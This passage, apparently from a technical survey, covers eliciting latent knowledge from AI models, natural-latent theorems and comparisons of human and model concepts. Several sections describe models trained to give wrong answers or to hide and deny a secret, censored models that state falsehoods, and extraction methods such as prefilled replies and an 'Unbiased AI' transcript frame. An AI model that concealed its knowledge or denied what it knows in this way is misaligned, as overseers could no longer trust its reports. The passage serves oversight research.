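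The most damaging objection is that the argument changes its subject. It begins with questions that have an objective answer in every case considered and ends with cases like the foreign pilot, where the answer depends on what people want. If those cases are excluded, as they are in the vault problem, a method that answered all the rest would be impressive but not paradoxical. A verifier still has a practical difficulty, because somebody has to decide where the unambiguous cases end, and the labels don't mark that boundary.

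### Models that answer as Alice or Bob

To find out which kind of reporter the training produces, researchers need models that give false answers while knowing the true ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. Every model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". In the addition questions, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. When asked whether a city is the capital of its region, he answers "yes" if it is the region's largest city.

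The researchers trained linear probes only on Alice's questions, where the correct answer is also what the model is about to output, so a probe could learn to detect either. The two differ on Bob's questions. The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their best probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. They also trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best of these scored 0.79, which they calculated as recovering 75% of the gap. A probe that learned Bob's errors scored 0.53, and one trained on Alice's correct answers scored 0.87.

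On average, these probes mostly tracked the truth, which is encouraging, but their results varied widely between sets of questions. On the harder test, the same method recovered 92% of the gap for questions about whether a review was positive and only 40% for a set of science questions. Results also depended on the layer. Probes on the middle layers generalized well, but some on later layers followed what the model was about to say, and both kinds could look equally good on Alice's questions alone. Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well on familiar questions as it does at the best layer. A verifier could apply this rule without any of Bob's answers, but the evidence for it comes from experiments in which those answers were available.

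The experiment is also easier than the vault because truth and Bob's rules are both human concepts, which the models learned from human labels or human text. A linear probe is far too simple to contain a model of a human observer, so it could act as a human simulator only if the language model had already computed what the human would say. That may be roughly what happened in the later layers. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can often pick the right one of two familiar concepts, but it doesn't show what happens when the model's own concept is unfamiliar.

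### Secrets with known answers

Bob gives wrong answers but doesn't hide anything. In 2025 researchers began to train models that use a piece of information and deny having it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, made three kinds. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. A second follows encoded instructions, for example to reply in Polish, and won't reveal them. The third gives advice that fits a user of one sex but denies knowing the user's sex when asked. Neither the secret word nor the user's sex appears explicitly in the training data, so those two models had to infer them.

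A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each model's secret with help from various techniques. The most effective ones needed no access to the secret-keeping model's internals. The researchers either wrote the start of its reply, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue, or had it write the user's side of the conversation. When the auditor questioned the models directly, these techniques revealed the encoded instruction and the user's sex more than 90% of the time. They worked much less well for the secret word, apparently because training had strongly suppressed that one English word, though asking for it in another language helped.

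Interpretability tools also helped the auditor, but less. The researchers used sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which shows which words a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. When they took the same readings from the original model, before it had learned any secret, the auditor generally did no better than with no readings. This control shows that the tools were detecting the secret and not just giving the auditor plausible guesses. One reason the tools helped less is that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, had found both approaches effective on a model with a secret word.

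Planting a secret can also make it too easy to find. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and user's-sex models without any unrelated conversations. This narrow training biased the activations towards the secret, which made the interpretability tools look unrealistically good. The researchers then added ten times as many unrelated examples, but they warn that secrets that arise during ordinary training may still be spread more widely through a network and harder to extract.

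Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used models that already withhold information, so they did not have to plant any. Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often make false statements about these subjects but sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have the information. The researchers wrote a test of 90 questions covering more than 1,500 facts, which they took from an uncensored model and checked with another.

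Several methods made the Qwen3 models more truthful, including showing them examples of truthful answers and fine-tuning them to be honest about unrelated topics. Another method replaced the usual chat format with an unfinished transcript. In it, a censored AI has answered the question and an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer it properly. The strongest methods also worked on larger models such as DeepSeek-R1, but none removed every falsehood. When the researchers asked a censored model to classify its own answers as true or false, it did nearly as well as an uncensored one.

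The "Unbiased AI" result is useful, but a verifier should treat it with caution because the model is still writing what a particular speaker would say, even if that speaker is better informed. Casademunt and colleagues could tell that the new answers were better because they already had the facts. Nobody has the facts in the vault case, and an "unbiased" observer who has seen only the footage would still say that the diamond is safe. *Split Personality Training* (2026) takes a related approach and trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the model knows, whereas other methods train a separate decoder to interpret the model's activations. A persona may have better access to the model's internal states, but it may still say what its trainers would expect to hear instead of reporting those states.

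These experiments all show that a model can contain information that doesn't appear in its ordinary answers, and that outsiders can sometimes recover it. They reveal little about a foreign ontology, because every secret was already a human concept. The auditor even knew what kind of secret to look for, and when the secret was the user's sex, it only had to choose between two words.

A harder test would use a model whose concepts don't divide the world as people do. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that forecasts society from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing the beliefs or preferences of individual people. If someone asked whether a particular person was happy, the model might have no stored answer for these techniques to find. The reporter would have to derive one from those principles, and nobody has a set of known answers to check it against.

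## Two Bayesian agents: when translation between world-models is guaranteed

All the training methods for the vault assumed there was a translation to learn. John Wentworth, who posed the pointers problem, has since looked for conditions under which a translation must exist. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who assign probabilities to everything and update them as evidence comes in. Their world-models of the same environment make identical predictions about what they will observe, but may explain those observations with completely different latent variables, a possibility that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives the conditions under which Alice can be certain that her concept is a function of Bob's latent variables, whatever they are.

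This work is based on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that the world allows short summaries of how its parts affect one another, that very different minds will learn roughly the same summaries, and that people's everyday concepts are among them. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* gives the example that someone who knows no botany can tell tulips from sunflowers after a glance at a few plants, but nobody could work out what was polite in Victorian society from a few examples alone. If the hypothesis is true, most concepts in an AI's goal should have human counterparts. The theorem identifies a class of concepts for which a translation must exist, but whether the hypothesis is true remains an empirical question.

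### Mediation and redundancy

Call the two observations X₁ and X₂, Alice's latent variable A and Bob's latent variable B. Each observation can be large, such as half of a photograph or a week of sensor readings. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of observations. Each of them also has a latent variable that accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. For Bob this means that, for every value b of his latent,

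P(x₁, x₂ | b) = P(x₁ | b) · P(x₂ | b)

Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. Their example is a die of unknown bias. A run of sixes makes another six more likely while you don't know the bias, but once you know it, earlier rolls don't help you predict later ones. The bias therefore mediates between the earlier and later rolls.

A latent variable L is redundant if each observation alone determines it, so that L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. For example, a bicycle's colour is redundant over small patches of a picture of the bicycle, because any one patch shows the colour. The colour may not mediate between the patches, since two neighbouring patches might also share a shadow.

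A natural latent satisfies both conditions. For example, temperature is a natural latent for two well-separated portions of a gas at equilibrium. Both portions have the same temperature, and measuring either portion gives a very precise estimate of it. Once you know the temperature, knowing the exact state of the molecules in one portion doesn't help you predict the state of those in the other.

*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* describes a natural latent as containing all and only the information that the observations share. A constant latent is trivially redundant, but it mediates only if the observations are already unrelated. A latent that records both observations in full always mediates, but it is usually not redundant, because neither observation alone is enough to reconstruct it.

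### Proving the theorem

The proof depends on a simpler result, that any mediator determines any redundant latent. Suppose Bob's latent B mediates between two patches of the bicycle picture, and that when B has the value b, the bicycle could still be red with probability p or blue with probability 1 − p. The patches are independent given b, so the first would show red and the second blue with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse would be equally likely. But two patches of the same bicycle always show the same colour, so 2p(1 − p) must be zero, and p is either 0 or 1. This holds for every value of B, so B determines the colour.

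Now suppose Alice's latent A is natural. She can calculate it from either observation, and the two calculations always agree. Bob gives the observations the same probabilities, so the calculations always agree in his model too. His latent mediates, so it determines A, by the argument about the patches. This half of the proof never uses the fact that A mediates, so A only needs to be redundant for a translation to exist.

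For the other half, suppose Alice has a guarantee that covers every latent Bob is allowed to use. Bob could use X₁ itself, which meets the mediation condition because once X₁ is known, nothing in it can still vary with X₂. Under the guarantee, A must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so A must be a function of X₂ as well. A is therefore redundant, and since Alice's latent also has to mediate, it is natural. Without the mediation requirement, any constant would qualify, because a constant is a function of anything.

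If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in their labels. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* describes an example in which Alice sorts plants into tulips and sunflowers, while Bob sorts them into "snarks" and "boojums" with slightly different limits on height and colour. Both ways of sorting predict the plants well, so Bob's snarks are the same as Alice's tulips, up to a small error.

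### Two thousand coin flips

Real concepts rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, so the theorem is useful only if small violations do little damage. Wentworth and Lorell measure the damage in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. For two observations, the uncertainty that remains about L once you know B is at most

ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂

Here ε_med measures how far B falls short of mediating, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the uncertainty about L that remains after seeing only X₁ or only X₂.

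In the worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which for a coin is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are X₁ and X₂, the bias is the mediator, and the median of the first batch is the redundant latent.

The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0. The first batch determines its own median, so ε₁ is also 0. The second batch usually but not always has the same median, and summing over all possible pairs of head counts gives ε₂ = 0.058 bits. As a rough check, 1,000 flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the medians are substantially uncertain only when the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. This has a probability of 0.06, and the uncertainty in that range is close to one bit, which gives about 0.06 bits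 overall.

Wentworth and Lorell first use the larger redundancy error for both batches, which gives a bound of 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. Estimating the uncertainty directly, with a normal approximation to the number of heads, gives about 0.041 bits. So the 0.058-bit bound is reasonably tight, and it means that knowing the bias removes at least 94% of Carol's uncertainty about the median.

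The median is still a poor summary of the coin. If the first batch had 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, but someone who knows only that heads were in the majority couldn't predict that. By a similar approximation, the batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and about 2.9 remain once you know the median. The median is therefore redundant but far from natural. The bias mediates perfectly but isn't redundant, because no number of flips reveals all its digits. Rounding it more coarsely makes it easier to recover from each batch, but the rounded value explains less of what the batches have in common.

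The bounds also depend on how someone groups the observations. Wentworth and Lorell note that treating 1,000 rolls of a die as 1,000 separate observations gives a poor bound, because the error grows with the number of observations. Treating them as two observations, each covering half the rolls, should give a much better bound.

### Why the AI has to be Alice

The theorem guarantees that Alice's concept is a function of Bob's latents, but not the reverse, since Bob's latents may contain much else. To read an AI's goal, a verifier needs the AI's concepts to be functions of human ones, so the AI has to take Alice's place and the verifier Bob's. If the AI's goal is u(A) and the theorem guarantees that A = g(B), where B is a latent in the verifier's world-model, then the verifier can express the goal as u(g(B)). This requires the AI's concept to be natural, but the verifier's latent only has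 to mediate.

A natural human concept gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose a person thinks in terms of a die's bias, and a neural network predicts the same rolls by storing the first 100 exactly. Anyone with access to this record can estimate the bias from it, as the theorem guarantees. But if the network's goal is for the seventeenth roll to be a six, that goal can't be expressed in terms of the bias. For the same reason, a proof that the human concept "diamond" appears somewhere in an AI's latents would not show whether the AI's goal uses it.

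*Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes what a researcher could check inside such a network. If some activations mediate between the first 100 numbers and the next 100, they must encode the bias, perhaps along with other information. If somebody can estimate the activations from either batch alone, the bias contains all the information in them. Someone trying to read a model's goals needs this second test. Activations that pass both tests are equivalent to the bias, up to the errors.

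Even then, the theorem shows only that g exists, not how to calculate it, and g may combine many human latents in a way that no word expresses. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, and over which parts of the world.

### How often the assumptions hold

Alice and Bob only need to agree about X₁ and X₂. When a commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* pointed out that AIs can learn from variables that people can't learn much from, the reply was that the theorem still applies wherever people and the AI make the same predictions. This is correct, but it limits the guarantee to parts of the world that people already predict as well as the AI does. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the vault, where only the AI can tell what many of the actions will do.

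Small disagreements can matter too, because the error bounds allow for imperfect mediation and redundancy but not for imperfect agreement. Suppose Alice is certain that two displays will show the same random number, 1,000 binary digits long. Bob agrees, except that he sees a 1% chance that the second display is broken and shows an unrelated number. Bob's probabilities differ from Alice's by only about 0.015 bits on the Kullback–Leibler measure that de Blanc used. The number is an exact natural latent in Alice's model. But Bob may use the second display as his latent, which leaves him with about 10 bits of uncertainty about what the first one shows. An unlikely failure that only one of them considers possible, such as a hacked camera, is enough to spoil the translation.

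The two agents must also divide their observations in the same way. If one agent takes X₁ to be a flower's height and X₂ its colour, its natural latent is the flower's species. If the other takes X₁ to be everything growing in the northern half of a well-mixed field and X₂ to be everything in the southern half, its natural latent is roughly the proportion of tulips. Both are reasonable concepts, but the theorem doesn't translate one into the other. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture observations that are separate in space or time. The right division is less obvious for a network that learned about the world from text.

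Finally, there may be no natural latent to find. An exact one exists only if the observations are independent given the value of something that each of them determines. For example, two thermometers might show whole numbers from 1 to 10 and never differ by more than two, with every pair of readings within that limit possible. Each reading must determine a redundant latent, so the latent has the same value whenever the first thermometer shows 1, whether the second shows 1, 2 or 3. It must keep that value whenever the second shows 3, even if the first shows 5, and so on up the scale. The latent is therefore a constant, which can't explain why the thermometers agree so well. Factor models, which psychologists use to infer traits from test scores, have a related problem. Their factors can stay indeterminate even when the model is well behaved, according to *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy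 and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026).

Many things people care about are also not redundant. *Condensation and Relevance* gives the example of a person's age, which you can work out from the birthdate on an identity card but not from the rest of the card. Whether the diamond is still in the vault may not show on any camera. The guarantee would not cover a goal defined over either fact, however familiar the concept. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* also predicts that everyday concepts such as cars and trees will turn out to be more complicated structures, built from several natural latents.

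Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect trained systems to use natural latents where they exist. First, every mediator contains at least the information in the natural latent, so a system with limited capacity that has to predict one observation from another should tend to keep that information and drop the rest. Second, the natural latent contains all the redundant information, so a system with unreliable inputs should tend to track it. Neither argument is a theorem, but both are plausible intuitions about what training favours, and there is some evidence that separately trained networks converge.

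### Later results

The condition that each observation determines the latent is strict, and researchers often use a weaker one. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* illustrates the weaker condition with a bathroom, where the temperature affects whether your mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Suppose that once you know the temperature, neither sign helps you predict the other, and that once you have seen either sign, the other doesn't help you estimate the temperature. You still can't work out the exact temperature from the signs. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent like this stochastic. They call a latent deterministic if each observation determines it. In the bathroom, the deterministic latent is probably whether the temperature is in the range where mirrors fog. Another commenter noticed that the example works only if goose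 pimples appear over nearly the same range.

Stochastic natural latents are easier to look for than deterministic ones, because you can search a dataset for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. But the translation theorem requires deterministic latents, so it matters whether every stochastic latent has a good deterministic one near it. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published what they presented as a proof that it does. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found a flaw, and *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026) describes counterexamples in which the error introduced by one step of the proof had no upper limit. The conjecture still looked true in numerical tests.

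Lorell reported a new proof in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* in August 2026, after about a month of work with large language models. The models wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof shows that, for any two observations with finitely many possible values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. People in the discussion soon reduced that constant to 698 and then to 96, and one of them reported that it cannot be lower than 1.948. A machine-checked proof can still prove the wrong statement, but one reader had already written the conjecture in Lean independently and confirmed that the proof covers that version too.

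The size of the constant matters in practice. Suppose a search finds a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits. With a constant of 96, the deterministic latent could have an error of up to 0.96 bits, close to the 1 bit that a yes-or-no concept can hold at most. A constant of 2 would limit the error to 0.02 bits.

Another extension deals with concepts that have parts. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (March 2026) explains a theory by Sam Eisenstat in which a world-model has many latent variables, each contributing to its own subset of the observations. Its main example is 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. A good model has a latent for the centre of each cluster, one for the centre of each group, and one for the shape that all the clusters share. For any set of points, the theory scores a model by adding up the entropy, or total uncertainty,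 of all the latents that contribute to that set. A perfect score equals the entropy of the points themselves, which means the latents contain no information that those points don't reveal.

If two models both have perfect scores everywhere, their concepts match, provided that each concept includes the broader latents above it. For example, a cluster's centre must be taken together with the centre of its group and the common shape. Agreement between two natural latents is the special case where one latent contributes to every observation. The general case is closer to how human concepts seem to be organised, since "tulip" falls under "flower". But when the scores are imperfect, information can leak from one concept into its neighbours, and a verifier may have to look at several machine concepts to recover one human concept.

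No one seems to have published a case of detecting a natural latent in a trained network. The closest experiments look for other kinds of hidden variable. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) describes a method for finding high-level variables in a network without an expert proposing them first. In a small network that had learned a divisibility task, one discovered variable had a correlation of 0.80 with a concept the researchers expected. Two other concepts scored 0.55 and 0.32 on a measure of how well the method recovered them, against at most 0.14 for controls. The researchers found the low scores hard to interpret because the network might have been using a different strategy, such as a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million. A verifier who failed to find a human concept in an AI would have the same difficulty.

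*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) tested whether activations in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, reveal hidden states that the researchers already knew. When the states were easy to infer from the input, the method recovered much of how one state leads to another. A control with an untrained transformer showed that this recovery was not specific to trained networks. When the states were hard to infer, the trained network did no better than the untrained one on the same measure. A search for natural latents would also need this control, because even random weights can preserve a pattern that is redundant throughout the input.

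## Object concepts in models and people: when two concepts count as the same

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem compares concepts by the information they carry about shared observations. Psychologists have a more practical method, which also works on machines. They show a participant three objects, such as a tomato, some milk and a table, and ask which is least like the other two. The answer depends on which objects are shown together. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) points out that people might pair the tomato with the milk when the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, since milk and wine have something more specific in common. Over many triples, the choices reveal which properties people use to compare things.

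### Choosing the odd one out

To recover those properties, researchers give each object i a list of weights xᵢ, one for each dimension and none of them negative. They adjust the weights until they predict which two objects in a triple people will pair:

P(i pairs with j) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

Suppose there are two dimensions, food and drink, with invented weights of (2, 0) for the tomato, (1.5, 1.5) for milk, (1, 2) for wine and (0, 0) for the table. The formula predicts that people will pair the tomato with the milk 91% of the time when the third object is the table, but only 17% of the time when it is wine. In a real experiment, the fitting procedure produces unlabeled dimensions, which people then name by looking at the objects with the highest weights.

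Du, Fu and colleagues applied this method to two models in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). Other researchers had already collected 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 everyday objects. These choices cover about 0.44% of all possible triples. Du and colleagues collected as many choices from ChatGPT-3.5, which received a name and short description of each object, and from Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which received the pictures. They kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the 66 that earlier work had found in people, so the equal numbers are not evidence of similarity.

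The dimensions themselves are better evidence. Thirty-one of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions had a correlation above 0.4 with some human dimension, as did 42 of Gemini's. Animals, food and technology appeared in both models' dimensions and in the human ones. Still, 0.4 is a low threshold for calling two concepts the same, because at that level one set of weights accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other.

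ChatGPT had no dimensions for colour or shape, but unlike the human dimensions, its dimensions separated wild animals from livestock and frozen treats from hot drinks. Gemini had some dimensions for shape but none for red or black. It also had a single "insect-related" dimension where people had one for animals and another for disgusting things. People also drew on more properties at once. It took 7 to 13 dimensions per object to predict their choices nearly as well as the full set did, compared with 3 to 8 for ChatGPT.

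Both models are several generations old. Part of the difference also comes from the experiment, since ChatGPT's choices moved closer to people's when it received descriptions of particular pictures. But other work has found similar differences. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that the concepts of a larger language model, Llama 3 70B, also diverged from human judgements on visual dimensions. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared about 4,442 words and found a gap between models and people in features that depend on the senses and on movement.

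The dimensions people use to compare objects don't always match single everyday concepts. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists labels for the 66 human dimensions, including "wood-related or brown" and "paper-related or flat". So when people compare a barrel with a violin, the dimension they use isn't quite the concept of wood.

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025), the other 2025 study in the same journal, compared people with VGG-16, a network that only classifies images. For each triple of pictures, the researchers took the two with the most similar activations near the output as the network's chosen pair. Using 20 million triples from 24,102 pictures of the same 1,854 objects, they found 70 dimensions for the network, compared with 68 for people. Two raters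 judged most of the human dimensions to be about meaning, but far more of the network's to be about appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks had the same bias.

Many of the network's dimensions nevertheless looked easy to name, and three checks supported the names. Heat maps showed that the relevant part of each picture drove the score, artificial images built to raise a score looked as the label predicted, and changing an object's colour, shape or background mostly had the expected effect. Yet when Mahner and colleagues compared the network's dimensions directly with the human ones, they found that a dimension that seemed to represent "animal" was low for some animals and high for cages and mesh. Anyone who had looked only at the highest-scoring pictures would have accepted the label, because the errors were among the other pictures. Overall, the network's similarities had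 a correlation of 0.55 with people's, and the network and people sometimes made the same choice based on different dimensions.

### Four standards for sameness

These studies measure how close two concepts are. A verifier building the translation T also has to choose among several standards for when two concepts count as the same.

Agreement on a sample of cases is the easiest criterion to check because it requires only some labelled examples. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) warn that a network can learn a concept called "has stripes" from human labels and still rely on textures or backgrounds that happen to accompany stripes. Such a concept passes the check as long as those features and stripes occur together in the sample, as "at the right-hand end" did in CoinRun.

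Requiring two concepts to agree on all possible cases would rule this out. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, call a translation sound if the new symbol applies to the same objects as the old one, as "noir" does for "black". But checking every case is infeasible even for tiny pictures. A ten-by-ten grid of black or white squares has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰, and a computer checking a billion per second would need around 40 trillion years. De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reach the same conclusion about models of data that change over time, and require a match only on observed sequences.

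Sometimes a proof can show that two concepts always agree, so there is no need to check individual cases. A triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, so "equilateral" and "equiangular" apply to the same triangles. The two concepts can still play different roles in reasoning. A faulty ruler will cause mistakes in a program that measures sides, but not in one that measures angles.

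The odd-one-out experiments use another standard, under which two concepts match if they have the same pattern of similarities to other concepts. This is attractive for a foreign ontology because each system compares objects only with one another, so nobody has to translate anything first. However, two patterns of similarities can match in more than one way. Suppose a system grades situations from 1 to 10 by how dangerous they are. Replacing every grade n with 11 − n leaves the distances between situations unchanged, so the similarities alone don't reveal which end of the scale is the dangerous one. A few known cases would settle that, but then the verifier is relying on extension again. A system can also have a concept that doesn't show up in its similarity judgments. ChatGPT can presumably say that strawberries are red, even though redness had no visible influence on its comparisons.

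Researchers can also train a network to agree with people about similarity. *When AI “thinks” like us*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, describes AligNet, a method that teaches vision models to relate objects that are close in meaning but look different. This training may well improve the models, but it also makes an odd-one-out test weaker evidence about them, because they would do well on it even if training had changed little else.

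Under the remaining standard, two concepts count as the same if they play the same causal role in reasoning. To check this, researchers have to alter the concept inside the system and see whether the system's conclusions change as a person's would. De Felice and colleagues give the example of a model of industrial equipment that represents temperature, thermal stress and wear correctly but connects them through a dense network, so an engineer can read each value without seeing how one affected another. The model's concepts would pass any test of extension, but nobody would know whether they had the right role. Putnam's Twin Earth is the opposite case, because a different liquid there does everything that water does, so the two concepts have the same role but different extensions.

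Language models can also get part of the role right and the extension wrong. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) asked models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology and then to use them. The definitions were correct about 94% of the time, but the models often failed to sort examples, produce new ones or edit a text to fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an alternating rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't. People who can explain a rhyme scheme can nearly always follow one, so asking for a definition is a reasonable way to test them, but a verifier can't assume the same connection in a model.

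Reading a model's goal accurately requires its concepts and the matching human concepts to agree on all possible cases, and the other standards matter as evidence of that agreement. Two concepts that agree on a thousand cases are more likely to agree on the next one if they also have the same neighbours and support the same inferences.

### Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts

Two translations of a word can apply in all the same situations and still differ in meaning. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist studying an unknown language whose speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" (the obvious translation) or "undetached rabbit part", since wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, and pointing at one is pointing at the other. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But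 asking this requires a translation of "is the same as", and the local phrase might mean "belongs to the same animal as". On that translation, "undetached rabbit part" fits everything the speakers say.

A network with a feature for rabbits raises the same question, and the answer could matter if the network's goal is to maximize the number of something. If it is counting rabbits, a rabbit that loses a leg still counts as one, but if it is counting attached parts, the total goes down. The verifier can therefore check whether the network values the situations before and after the loss equally. If it does, the feature could still refer to parts, with the network counting groups of parts that belong to one animal. That reading ranks every situation in the same way as "rabbits", so the verifier can use either. Quine's problem seems less serious for reading goals than for theories of meaning, because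 any ambiguity that remains after readings are adjusted in this way makes no difference to what the system prefers.

Putnam's argument, which is harder to set aside, relies on a result in logic. If a set of sentences is consistent and there are enough objects, there is a way to assign objects and properties to its words that makes every sentence true. So we can't conclude that an interpretation is the intended one just because it makes the sentences true.

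In the vault example, the sentences are the human answers that train the reporter, and the objects are the predictor's activations. Training searches for an interpretation of those activations that makes the answers true. Suppose 1,000 scenes produce 1,000 different patterns of activation. Then for any list of yes-or-no answers, one can choose a set of patterns for "the diamond is present" to stand for so that every answer is correct. Even if five of the answers are mistaken, some interpretation makes them true too. A reporter that learned this interpretation would not have to simulate a human observer. It would be translating faithfully, but under an interpretation nobody intended. Unlike a human speaker, who could object to being misread, the predictor gives no such feedback.

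Some scrambled interpretations are as harmless as the rabbit parts. If "the diamond" refers to an egg, but the meaning of "is in the vault" is changed to compensate, the whole sentence can still be true in exactly the same situations as before. The dangerous interpretations fit the training answers but are wrong in other cases. More training answers would rule out some of these, but there is always another that fits the longer list.

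David Lewis replied to Putnam in 1984 that some interpretations are better than others because some properties are more natural than others. When a word's use fits several candidates, he argued, the word refers to the more natural one. Natural latents could be seen as one attempt to specify exactly which candidates are more natural. Lewis's reply is plausible, but to use it, a verifier has to know what counts as natural for a machine.

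### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

The same difficulty has appeared in causal abstraction, a method researchers use on real networks to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. One example is a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "yes" if the shapes match within both pairs or within neither. The proposed algorithm works out whether each pair matches, then whether the two results agree. To find out if the network does this, researchers look for the place where it stores "the first pair matches".

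They use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, and assign some of those coordinates to that variable. Then they run the network on one input, overwrite the assigned coordinates with their values from another input, convert everything back with φ⁻¹ and finish the run. For the input square, square, circle, triangle, the original answer is "no", and overwriting "match" with "no match" should change it to "yes". The interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

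Most researchers require the map φ to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this requirement, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs produce different activations. Their definitions also require the algorithm and the network to give the same outputs on the inputs considered, but in experiments they found excellent matches even for networks that couldn't do the task. When the task was to finish sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", untrained language models with random weights reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy with flexible maps. One possible explanation is that a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm itself, as long as the activations still identify the input.

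Restricting φ to linear maps avoids the trivial result, but the restriction is hard to justify. Some researchers think that individual neurons encode concepts, others that linear subspaces of the activations do, and others that the encoding can take any form. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. A verifier who accepts only linear maps may therefore miss a concept that the goal depends on, but a verifier who accepts any map will find concepts that the network doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues conclude that nobody has a principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

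They also found that simpler maps are enough for a perfect match as training goes on, which suggests a partial answer. A verifier could measure how complicated a map has to be before it fits, and use an untrained copy of the same network as a control, as in the experiments on hidden states. The odd-one-out method seems to do reasonably well by this standard, since Du and colleagues found that dimensions fitted to random representations had no interpretable meaning. Even if a map passes this control, it may not describe how the network uses the concept.

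### Whether models are converging on shared concepts

Verifiers would have more reason to trust simple maps if very different systems ended up with the same concepts. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that networks with different designs, objectives and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They found that the better a language model was, the more its pattern of similarities between items resembled that of vision models, but the agreement was modest, reaching about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

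Later tests have looked for individual dimensions that recur across networks. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* found that vision networks of varied design share a set of dimensions, and that these shared dimensions best match human brain activity. A network reduced to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions still resembled the brain almost as closely. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) collects similar findings from brain recordings, children's learning of concepts and the perception of smells.

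*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) tested whether the dimensions that models share predict human choices in the odd-one-out task. It divided the representations of each of 162 models into 50 dimensions, ranked the dimensions by how consistently they reappeared in other models, and used each half of the ranking separately to predict the choices. The more widely shared half predicted 42% of choices and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. People also found the shared dimensions easier to interpret.

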